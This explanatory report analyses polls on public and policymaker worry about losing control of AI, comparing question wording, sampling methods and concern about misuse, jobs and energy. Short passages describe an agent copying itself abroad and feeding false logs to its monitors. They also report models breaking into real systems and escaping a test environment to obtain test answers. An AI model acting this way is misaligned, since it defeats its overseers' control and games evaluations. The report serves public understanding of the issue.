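# Public and Policymaker Concern About Losing Control of AI: How It Forms and What It Tracks

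## What loss of control means, and what polls can measure

Concern about losing control of artificial intelligence is the worry that AI systems will act outside human direction, in ways that people cannot correct or stop. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it in the early decades of computing, and since 2023 pollsters have regularly asked the public about it. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, lists loss of control among the incidents that AI developers must report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assess it separately from cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

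There is now plenty of polling on the fear of losing control of AI, but it is not obvious what the results measure. A voter who tells a pollster that AI could escape human control may be reacting to laboratory findings, a news story, a dislike of technology companies or a film. The phrase "loss of control" also has more than one meaning.

### Sudden and gradual loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A chatbot that ignores its instructions and insults customers does not meet this definition, because its owner can still switch it off.

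Sudden loss of control is the form familiar from films. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, gives three conditions for it: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it in a setting that gives it the opportunity. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision) that manages a firm's computers might copy itself to rented machines abroad, feed false logs to the staff who monitor it, and keep running after they shut down the original. Experts disagree sharply about how likely such a loss of control is. Some find even human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first.

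In the gradual form of loss of control, no AI has to rebel. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people to work, spend and pay taxes. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and a firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to competitors that don't. Each handover to AI can look sensible to the person who makes it, but eventually nobody can reverse their combined effect. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) treats gradual emergence as the more likely course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, pointing out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

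Legislators have no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, compared existing definitions. Some require superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, while others require only a "sufficiently capable machine". They also differ on whether people could regain control. One of the loosest definitions, in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system that deviates from rules its operators have set. Read literally, that includes many ordinary software faults.

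Stix and colleagues propose a scale instead. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. They fear that false alarms over small failures will make people sceptical about serious ones. The scale also helps in interpreting polls. If pollsters ask about "losing control of AI" without defining it, one respondent may be thinking of extinction and another of an app that would not cancel a subscription.

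### Misuse, accidents and job loss

AI can cause harm through misuse, accidents or job loss while people remain in charge of it. Misuse is harm that people do with AI, as when a gang has a chatbot write emails that trick hospital staff into giving up their passwords. In an accident, the AI gets something wrong. For example, a hospital's software misplaces a decimal point and a patient receives ten times the right dose, and the staff then find the fault and fix it. Job loss can happen even when the software works, as when a translation agency buys it and lets its translators go.

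Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, so the term describes an outcome rather than a cause. Losing control of AI is one proposed cause, and a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen is another. A poll about extinction therefore also measures some fear of misuse.

Real cases are harder to classify than these examples. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's network. Someone may have told it to attack, in a test or in earnest. It may have exceeded its instructions because breaking in was the quickest way to finish another task. Or a criminal may be running it, which makes the break-in misuse. The company's logs could look much the same in each case. Incidents that two developers disclosed in July 2026 show how small the difference can be between following instructions and exceeding them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents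 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that broke into real systems while largely doing what a hacking test asked of them, though one carried on after recognising that its target was real. OpenAI (2026) describes models that broke out of a test environment and into another company's servers to get the test's answers.

One kind of harm can also lead to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that someone could deliberately build or instruct an AI to undermine human control, in which case misuse would cause loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues describe the replacement of workers as the mechanism by which humans gradually lose control, so a voter who worries about layoffs may recognize the first part of that process but not the loss of control that follows.

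The label people choose depends partly on what they think AI is. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for policymakers, distinguishes people who see mostly hype, people who see a powerful but normal technology, and people who expect superintelligence. The first group thinks the alarm over AI-driven cyberattacks is overrated, the second expects defences to catch up over a couple of decades, and the third sees systems slipping beyond human control. People in all three groups can read the same incident report without changing their views.

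### Likelihood, concern, priority and policy

Pollsters ask at least four different questions about loss of control: how likely people think it is, how worried they are about it, how it ranks against everything else, and whether they would support a particular law. Headlines often treat the answers as interchangeable. Concern, in the strict sense, is how worried a person says they are when asked about a risk, which is the second question. The third question is about salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the things a person is thinking about, whether or not anyone has just brought it up.

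Dana, a hypothetical school-bus driver in Ohio, thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will escape human control in her lifetime, so a pollster who asks about likelihood would record her answer as "unlikely". She is still very concerned, because 5% seems horribly high when she thinks about her grandchildren. When a pollster asks what the government should work on, she names her rent, her health insurance and the state of the roads, and doesn't think of AI. She strongly supports compulsory safety tests for AI, which as far as she can tell would cost her nothing, but she opposes a halt to AI development because her son wires data centres. Four pollsters could interview people like Dana in the same week and accurately report that voters think loss of control is unlikely, are very concerned about it, don't name it as a priority, and want AI safety tests required by law.

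Many voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't rank it among their top two issues. In a survey of 3,008 registered US voters in May and June 2026, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, while 6% put AI in their top two. The Argument's headline, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, goes too far, because a person can care a great deal about an issue they rank third.

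The wording of a question determines which of the four it measures. AP-NORC's *2026: The public's priorities and expectations*, from a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked respondents to name up to five issues for the government in their own words. This measures salience, because people mention AI only if it is already on their minds. A July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, instead asked US voters about a statement published that year by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. The statement says extinction risk from AI should be a "global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of the 1,001 voters agreed. Although the question included the word "priority", respondents could agree without giving anything up, so the result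 measures agreement.

The statement is also an example of framing, which means presenting an issue so that one aspect stands out, in this case extinction. A pollster who asked about AI while emphasizing jobs or competition with China might well get different answers from the same people.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), which draws on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, treats perceived risk and trust in companies and government as separate predictors of support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. The separation makes sense because someone who thinks catastrophe is improbable may still want a ban if they distrust AI companies.

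For officials, the nearest equivalent of salience is policy attention, meaning the time they spend on an issue and the action they take on it. Researchers can measure it by counting statements, letters, hearings, bills and votes. It does not necessarily rise and fall with public worry.

### What each kind of study can establish

A representative poll starts from a random draw, so nearly everyone in the country has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC (2025) interviewed 1,146 US adults from such a panel on 4–8 December 2025, with a margin of error of 4 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.9 points (1.96 × √(0.25/1,146)); panel design and weighting typically account for the difference. The combined margin for comparing two such polls is nearly 6 points, so a reported three-point rise in AI worry may well be sampling error.

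Opt-in panels consist of people who signed up to take surveys online, often for pay. Pollsters weight their answers so that the sample matches the census. In 2021, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, compared three opt-in sources with three random-draw panels, covering 29,937 adults in all, and published the result as *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

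The errors can be worst for rare opinions. In December 2023 an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center repeated the question word for word on a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and 3% of under-30s agreed, according to the television station WPXI. Pew attributes the difference to "bogus respondents", according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). If one person in ten ticks "agree" to everything, a view that 3% hold shows up at about 13%. The same problem could inflate opt-in figures for the share of voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity.

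Enns and Marshall (2026) dissent, arguing in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that a random draw is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy. They work for Verasight, which sells both kinds of survey, so they have an interest in the question, but they have a point, because a random draw helps only if the people drawn answer. A sensible compromise is to trust an opt-in panel more for measuring changes over time, where its biases may stay roughly constant, than for measuring how common an unusual belief is.

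A convenience sample is made up of people who were easy to reach. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* can show what people connected with one event thought, but not what the country thinks. Sometimes no better sample is available. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, a group with no public register from which to draw a random sample. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work. The researchers sensibly asked separately how probable respondents thought a catastrophe was and how much risk they would accept.

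None of these designs shows what causes an opinion. To study causes, researchers randomly split participants into groups, show one group a message, and compare the groups afterwards. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents rated on seven-point scales whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, how predictable its consequences are and whether it requires regulation, before starting the experimental part. An opt-in sample is less of a problem in an experiment, because careless respondents end up in both groups, where they mostly make the effect harder to detect. But the setting is unrealistic, since participants typically read one message with no counterargument and answer within minutes. An experiment can show that a warning is able to change people's opinions without showing whether warnings are what changed public opinion.

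### What the concern might track

Seven explanations for public worry about losing control are in play, and each predicts something different.

| If concern follows… | …the data should show |
|---|---|
| Technical evidence | Worry climbs as AI's measured abilities climb, and people who know the research worry more than people who do not, whatever their party |
| Expert warnings | Worry jumps after prominent statements by scientists, mostly among people who heard them and trust scientists |
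| News events | Worry rises sharply after an incident, most among people who follow the news, and then fades |
| Personal economic exposure | People in jobs that AI can do worry most, and worry rises with layoffs in their line of work |
| Distrust of companies | The same people worry about every AI risk, from privacy to extinction, and their answers barely react to events |
| Party cues | Democrats and Republicans move apart after their leaders take sides, starting with the politically attentive |
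| Organised campaigns | Worry, and above all support for the campaigners' preferred law, rises where and when they spend money |

The table's predictions overlap. The July 2026 break-ins were technical evidence, news and campaign material almost at once, so a rise in worry afterwards would fit three of its rows. Distrust of AI companies may also be a result of fear as well as a cause, since people who have become frightened of AI have a reason to stop trusting the companies that make it.

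Climate researchers have faced the same problem for longer. In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) combined 74 US surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a quarterly index of concern and tested five possible causes against it: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, advocacy, and cues from political leaders. Leaders' cues and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Scientific information had very little effect. Media coverage was important, but it largely resulted from what leaders did and how the economy was doing. If fear of losing control of AI works the same way, better evidence about AI will do little to raise or calm it.

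That is far from certain, and the climate findings are not entirely stable. Extreme weather had no effect in the first study, but Carmichael and Brulle's *Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* extended the period to 2013 and found one. The AI record is also much shorter. The climate researchers began with 36 quarters of data to separate five causes, while AI researchers have seven causes to separate and about 16 quarters since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Trends alone cannot separate the explanations over so short a period, so most of the evidence has to come from comparing groups of people, from polls taken just before and after a particular event, and from experiments.

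## How many people fear losing control of AI

About three-quarters of American adults say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac describes its question as being about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", so even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could say they are very concerned. The question also doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, only 33% said that autonomous AI agents concerned them more than humans using AI to do harm. At least 40% of the sample must therefore have been concerned about human survival but didn't pick agents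 as the bigger worry.

Politico polled more than 2,000 adults in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of them saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 22% saw a very small risk or none. Of all respondents, 17% were "almost certain" that AI could wipe everyone out. The timing of the poll was unusual because a researcher had just left Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing down.

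Those figures don't support the word "terrified" in the headline. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about the same poll, has the more accurate title. Still, one respondent may use "moderate" for a 5% chance and another for 50%.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published two days after the Politico poll, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is closer to a measure of fear of losing control than either of the survival questions, because it excludes harm that people use AI to cause.

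### From 73% to 9%

Other polls produce much lower numbers. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed US adults online about AI and many other subjects. Respondents rated predictions that included "AI will destroy humanity" (Android Central, *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*). In Britain in 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charitable funders, gave people three blank spaces to list the things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years.

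| Question | Result | Pollster, sample and date |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll: US adults, September 2026 |
| How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely | Yahoo/YouGov: 1,770 US adults, 23–27 October 2025 |
| How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | The Argument: 3,008 US registered voters, 29 May–3 June 2026 |
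| Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years? (own words) | 9% name AI | Rethink Priorities: 1,452 British adults, 31 July–2 August 2024 |

*The questions are paraphrased.*

Dana, the hypothetical bus driver with the 5% estimate, could contribute to all four results. She would tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, but tell Yahoo and The Argument that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. She would write nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic if given three blank spaces.

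The gap between 73% and 9% cannot all be attributed to wording. The surveys span more than two years, the lowest figure is British, and The Argument's sample leaves out adults who are not registered to vote. The answer scales also measure different things. Respondents can say they are very concerned about any number of dangers but can list only three, so they may leave AI off the list because nuclear war and climate change come to mind first.

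The best rough guide to how much answers vary by date is a question YouGov has asked Americans since 2023, about how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 46% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned, in a sample of 20,810 (YouGov). The figure was 43% among 1,989 respondents that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% among 1,110 adults in late 2024 (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). By the start of April 2026, it was back up to 45% among 1,099 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026). The results have therefore varied by as much as ten points with the same wording.

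That series may also not show changes within groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from later in 2026, reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed.

The choice of country probably explains less. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, had earlier asked Americans and Dutch people to name likely causes of extinction in their own words. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI, and Britain's 9% falls between the two.

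The gap between 53% and 27% is harder to explain. In both surveys, taken about seven months apart, Americans rated how likely a catastrophe is, and nothing in the YouGov series suggests that fear halved in between. One possible cause is the way people respond to a list of predictions. In the Yahoo survey, 61% called it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", yet 63% called it likely that AI will grow too advanced for people to control. Since the two shares add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents must have called both likely.

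Those two answers could both be right, because a system might escape control without being smarter than people. A more likely explanation is that many respondents use "somewhat likely" to mean "could be". They had also just answered nearly twenty questions about AI content and chatbots, including whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and this may not have prepared them well to estimate the odds of extinction.

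### "Could", "will" and "by when"

Poll results seem to differ greatly depending on whether the question asks what AI "could" do or what it "will" do. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a Miami radio station's report on a YouGov survey of registered voters, reports that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the human race's existence. In a YouGov survey four months earlier, only 44% of adult citizens said AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and 46% said they were concerned about that possibility.

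In 2023, results for a question with "could someday" and questions with "will" differed by about 30 points. Quinnipiac's 73% in September 2026 is 28 points above YouGov's 45% in April. Much of the shock in the September headlines may therefore come from the choice between "could" and "will", although there were also five months of alarming news between the two polls.

Another part of the 28-point gap comes from people with no opinion. YouGov offered a "not sure" option, and 18% chose it. In the Quinnipiac University poll, only about 2% gave no answer. Excluding these people from both polls raises YouGov's figure to 54% (45 out of 83) and Quinnipiac's to 74%, which cuts the gap to about 20 points. This assumes that unsure people would split the same way as everyone else, but they may well be less worried.

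Polls find much less concern about extinction from AI when the question sets a deadline. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within 10 years and within 50. It estimated that 9% of the population thought this at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The same people answered both questions, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. YouGov's 44% from that month came from a question with no deadline, so some of those respondents may have been thinking of the distant future.

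Question order, on the other hand, seems to matter little. YouGov's first poll in April 2023 asked about extinction only after asking about AI overtaking human intelligence and about a pause in AI development. After critics objected that this would frighten people, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence, moved the pause to the end and let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% were concerned about extinction.

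In the same survey, 43% were concerned about the human race ending before any cause was mentioned, and 46% were then concerned about AI ending it, although the first possibility includes the second. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific event seems more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming AI may still have a similar effect. In a survey from February and March 2026, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with the 45% who were concerned about AI doing so a few weeks later. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

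### AI compared with aliens

Some people express concern about almost any catastrophe a pollster mentions. In April 2023, YouGov asked about nine possible causes of extinction, and one respondent in ten was concerned about all nine. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). An alien invasion concerned 25%.

If between 10% and 25% of people say they are concerned about whatever they are asked about, then perhaps 20 to 35 points of the 46% reflect concern about AI itself. This correction is crude, since some people sincerely fear aliens, but it suggests that 46% overstates the concern specific to AI.

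Fear of AI drops less than fear of aliens when respondents have to choose among threats. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 US adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. Nuclear war led with 55%, while 16% picked robots or AI and 2% picked an alien invasion. The share for aliens was more than nine-tenths lower than in the 2023 question on concern, and the share for AI was about two-thirds lower.

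Britons have become more likely to pick AI from a list of possible causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to about 17% in 2023. The list itself prompts some of these answers, though, since only 9% of Britons wrote AI down when Rethink Priorities gave them blank spaces a year later. By contrast, more people wrote down climate change (58%) than chose it from YouGov's list (38%). Rethink Priorities suggests that fewer people wrote down AI because they may not think of it as a route to extinction until someone mentions it, or because they may think of it but feel silly writing it down.

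There is a little evidence on the second explanation. In its American survey, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess how many other people thought extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18%, twice the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People who are embarrassed by a belief may be more willing to attribute it to others than to admit it, so the 9% could be a slight undercount. Respondents may also have simply misjudged what other people think.

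Rethink Priorities points out that respondents who say they are "concerned" about an outcome might mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they are anxious about it. When it asked instead, in spring 2023, how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all. Few people had used the technology much at that time.

Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, who described their feelings about AI in their own words. One in ten said they were afraid or called it dangerous, down from 16% in 2023, and 1% mentioned science-fiction fears.

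Perhaps three-quarters of US adults accept that AI could threaten human survival and say that this concerns them. Perhaps a quarter to a half call such an outcome likely when a pollster asks about it without setting a deadline. Probably about a tenth would raise it unprompted, although the surveys behind that figure are old enough that the share may have grown.

### What people mean by control

Most of these questions are about extinction and don't mention control, but the Yahoo survey covered both. In it, 63% of respondents thought it likely that humans won't be able to control AI, and 53% thought AI would destroy humanity. At least one in ten therefore expected people to lose control of AI without expecting it to destroy humanity, a concern that questions about extinction don't measure.

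In a June 2026 Fox News poll, 79% of voters said that they control technology and only 20% said that it controls them. This seems to contradict the Yahoo result. Fox used a good sample, drawn at random from a national voter file, but the question was about technology in general and the respondent's own life. The result is unlikely to reflect much about AI, because Fox reports that the split is the same as it was nearly 30 years ago, before smartphones and ChatGPT.

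People also tend to expect AI to cause more trouble for society than for themselves. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society, while 28% expected negative effects on their own lives. Someone could therefore answer both the Fox and Yahoo questions sincerely if they felt in control of their phone but doubted that anyone would control AI.

At work, control has yet another meaning. *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (2026), an article from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation based on several surveys and focus groups, is largely about who owns the technology and who gains from it. Workers want a say over what they do and produce. Among business owners and executives, 86% agreed that full ownership and control of their AI systems, data and models should be a priority, and 56% were concerned that competitors would benefit from models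 trained on their firm's data. These workers and executives could truthfully say they fear losing control of AI and mean losing it to an employer or a supplier, even if the AI works exactly as its makers intended.

The gradual form of losing control, in which people hand over one decision after another, may worry more Americans than extinction does. In one survey, YouGov found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", while 45% were concerned about the end of the human race. Each respondent saw a random ten of the fifteen harms, so the groups behind the two figures overlap but are not identical. The phrase about oversight is also vague, and could mean anything from a civilisation that can no longer control its own future to an insurer's software turning down a claim that a manager could still approve. Pollsters could learn more by asking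 whether AI systems will act in ways that nobody can correct or stop, and then asking respondents what they had pictured.

### Who pays for the poll

Campaign groups commission many of the polls on AI risk, and they have an interest in alarming results. A sponsor can choose the questions, introduce them with a frightening statement, or leave out results it dislikes. It makes sense to compare these polls with surveys by universities and the media before trusting or dismissing them.

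Three sponsors of different kinds published or ran surveys in October 2025, so their results can be roughly checked against each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, found that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. That condition makes the statement easy to accept, even for someone who expects the safeguards to be there. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October, and 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society. Yahoo's 53% dates from the end of the month.

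These questions differ so much that the closeness of the three numbers is partly luck. Still, the most alarming answer came from Yahoo's poll rather than the campaigners', because Yahoo asked about AI destroying humanity, not just harming it. The highest figures of September 2026 also came from a university and from news organisations. Some of the lowest figures on record come from Rethink Priorities, which publishes on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers take extinction by AI very seriously. If sponsors' sympathies decided the results, the campaigners and Rethink Priorities would have reported the highest figures.

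A loaded introduction to a poll question may change answers less than critics fear. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave respondents one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. A plain version got 57% support. A version that quoted technology leaders on the "profound risks to society and humanity" got 61%, and one that added the critics' reply got 60%. With roughly 330 people in each group, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. However, the test measured support for a policy, and fear may be easier to influence.

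News organisations also have interests, mainly in attracting readers. Reuters polled 4,415 US adults in May 2023, and 61% agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed. HotHardware's headline, *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity*, described this belief about risk as fear. Later coverage of a poll can also omit its sponsor. WIOD credits its figures to YouGov without mentioning a client, so its audience cannot tell whether anyone with a stake in the answer paid for the question.

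Selective publication is the hardest problem to rule out, because outsiders can't see unpublished results. It happens outside campaign groups too. YouGov notes that it left 55 questions out of its April 2026 release, though many of those probably had nothing to do with AI.

### Outside the United States and Britain

There is much less evidence from outside the United States and Britain. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published between 2011 and 2025. The United States accounted for 28.3% of them, Germany for 9.6%, the United Kingdom for 9.2% and China for 8.4%. Most research outside the United States and Britain is therefore spread thinly over many countries, and little of it deals with powerful future systems. The review found artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual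 work, "almost absent" from the empirical studies. Researchers more often asked about medical diagnosis, policing or self-driving cars.

The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because Biały and colleagues searched with English terms and would have missed many surveys in other languages. The Dutch figure of 11% is a small sign that the fear of extinction by AI is not limited to English-speaking countries. It can't show whether people share that fear in China, India or Brazil, whose governments will influence how the technology develops.

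## Loss of control compared with misuse, jobs and energy costs

More Americans are concerned about people doing harm with AI than about AI doing harm on its own. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults which concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity.

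A choice like this shows only which of the two worries is greater. Since 73% of the same sample were concerned about AI threatening human survival, many respondents probably fear both.

### Misuse and autonomous AI

Quinnipiac ran its poll after a series of warnings about rogue agents, which gave people more reason than usual to choose that answer, but most didn't. Quinnipiac gives no earlier figure for the question, so the 33% could be a sharp rise or no change. The wording also covers only part of what loss of control means. A respondent who worries about society gradually handing its decisions to AI had no obvious answer to choose, because that scenario doesn't involve an agent attacking anyone.

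The CBS News poll published on 18 September 2026 let respondents say they were worried about both risks. Most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more were worried that people would use the models to do harm. Both polls found more concern about misuse than about autonomous AI, but a reader who saw only Quinnipiac's 33% would not know that a majority in the CBS poll feared autonomous AI.

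The order is the same when people rate a longer list of worries. *What concerns people about AI?*, a study by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking, asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The top three were people using AI to spread misinformation, run scams and control populations. Job losses came fourth. "Ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh and superintelligence thirteenth, just above low-quality AI content.

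The sample is small and came from an online recruitment platform, so the exact order in the middle of the list means little. The top three's lead is more reliable, because their margins of error don't overlap with those of any item below fourth place. Even the lower-ranked items averaged above 2 ("somewhat concerned"), except for the possible suffering of AI systems.

Familiarity is one plausible reason for the order. Many people have received a scam message or seen a fake video, but almost nobody has dealt with an AI that refused to be switched off. If familiarity is the reason, the ranking reflects what people have encountered more than which danger they would consider worse if it happened. The study's wording fits this explanation, because its short definition of superintelligence calls it a "hypothetical scenario", while its definition of scams mentions someone faking the voice of a person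 you know.

### Human control and protecting workers

People rate protecting jobs and keeping AI under human control as about equally important when asked about each separately. On 24–28 September 2026, AP-NORC asked 2,140 US adults from a randomly drawn panel how important several goals were for the government's handling of AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. Smaller majorities said so of limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

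The question let respondents call every goal very important, yet they put human control about 30 points above innovation and competition with China. A gap that large shows that they were not simply agreeing with everything.

These answers are about policy, though, and don't show how many people fear that AI will escape control. Likewise, a retired person can think the government should protect workers without having an opinion about how many jobs AI will replace.

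Some people's worries about jobs are hard to separate from their worries about losing control of AI. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job losses, including his own, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He then brought up *The Terminator* and said he had no way to control where the technology was going. A poll that allowed only one answer would record him as a voter worried about jobs.

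When pollsters make people choose, more seem to worry about jobs than about losing control of AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's July 2026 essay on control reports that voters "lean toward economic concerns" when asked whether AI disrupting the economy or AI falling out of human control worries them more. The essay gives no percentages, but "lean" suggests a modest lead. It appeared the same month OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins, so the polling was probably too early to capture much of the reaction.

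Similarly, when the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a US think tank, had 1,000 voters rank their top concerns about AI during the Biden administration, national security and job losses ranked above machines gaining control (*New AI poll reveals elites are way out of step*). The poll is too old to show what voters think now, but it suggests that they were more concerned about job losses than loss of control well before AI agents became news.

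### The country's jobs and one's own

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but most workers aren't concerned about losing their own to it. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 adults, 70% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, and only 7% expected an increase. White-collar and blue-collar workers were about equally likely to expect a reduction (71% and 73%). Among the 800 employed respondents, 30% were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21%.

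Fox News got nearly the same two results that month in a poll of 1,001 registered voters. In that poll, 59% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years, and 31% of employed voters were worried about their own jobs. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll in which 63% expected fewer jobs.

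A good part of the gap could reflect accurate expectations rather than wishful thinking, because the 70% includes anyone who expects even a small decrease in jobs. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine out of ten workers who thought their own job was safe.

The two questions also cover different losses. A law firm that stops hiring trainees reduces job opportunities without making any current employee's job obsolete. The students who would have applied may be very worried, but Quinnipiac asked only people with jobs about obsolescence.

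Tamilla Triantoro, who teaches business analytics at Quinnipiac University, observes that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it. Some of this is probably wishful thinking, but workers also know their own jobs better than other people's, including which parts a machine would struggle with.

The same pattern appears outside work. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports an April 2026 Fox News poll in which 56% of voters said AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% said it helps. Asked about their own lives, 30% said it hurts, 26% said it helps and 43% said it makes no difference. In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. compared each person's concern about AI's effects on society with their concern about its effects on their own life, and found that 43% were more concerned about society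 and 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

Lower-wage workers seem to be an exception. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 49% of them thought they could lose their jobs to AI, and 56% thought they might have to change jobs. But Quinnipiac asked about concern rather than what could happen, so the difference between this 49% and Quinnipiac's 30% comes at least partly from the wording.

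In a Fox News poll, 66% of voters were extremely or very concerned about AI in general, while 31% of workers were worried about their own job. Fox News concludes that voters are less concerned about AI taking their jobs than about its overall influence. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that voters fear AI itself more than unemployment. "Concern about AI" can include concern about the country's jobs, and most of the same voters expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Voters were also more likely to be extremely or very concerned about inflation (86%) and unemployment (73%) than about AI.

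Fear for one's own job may also be catching up. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 21% to 30% in eleven months, more than sampling error would easily produce, but Fox's 31% had not changed since November.

### Electricity bills and data centres

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, give people something local to object to. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their community and 24% supported it. When opponents were asked whether each of three possible reasons applied, 72% said yes to electricity costs, 64% to water use and 41% to noise. About 47% of all adults (0.72 × 65%) therefore opposed a local data centre at least partly because of electricity costs.

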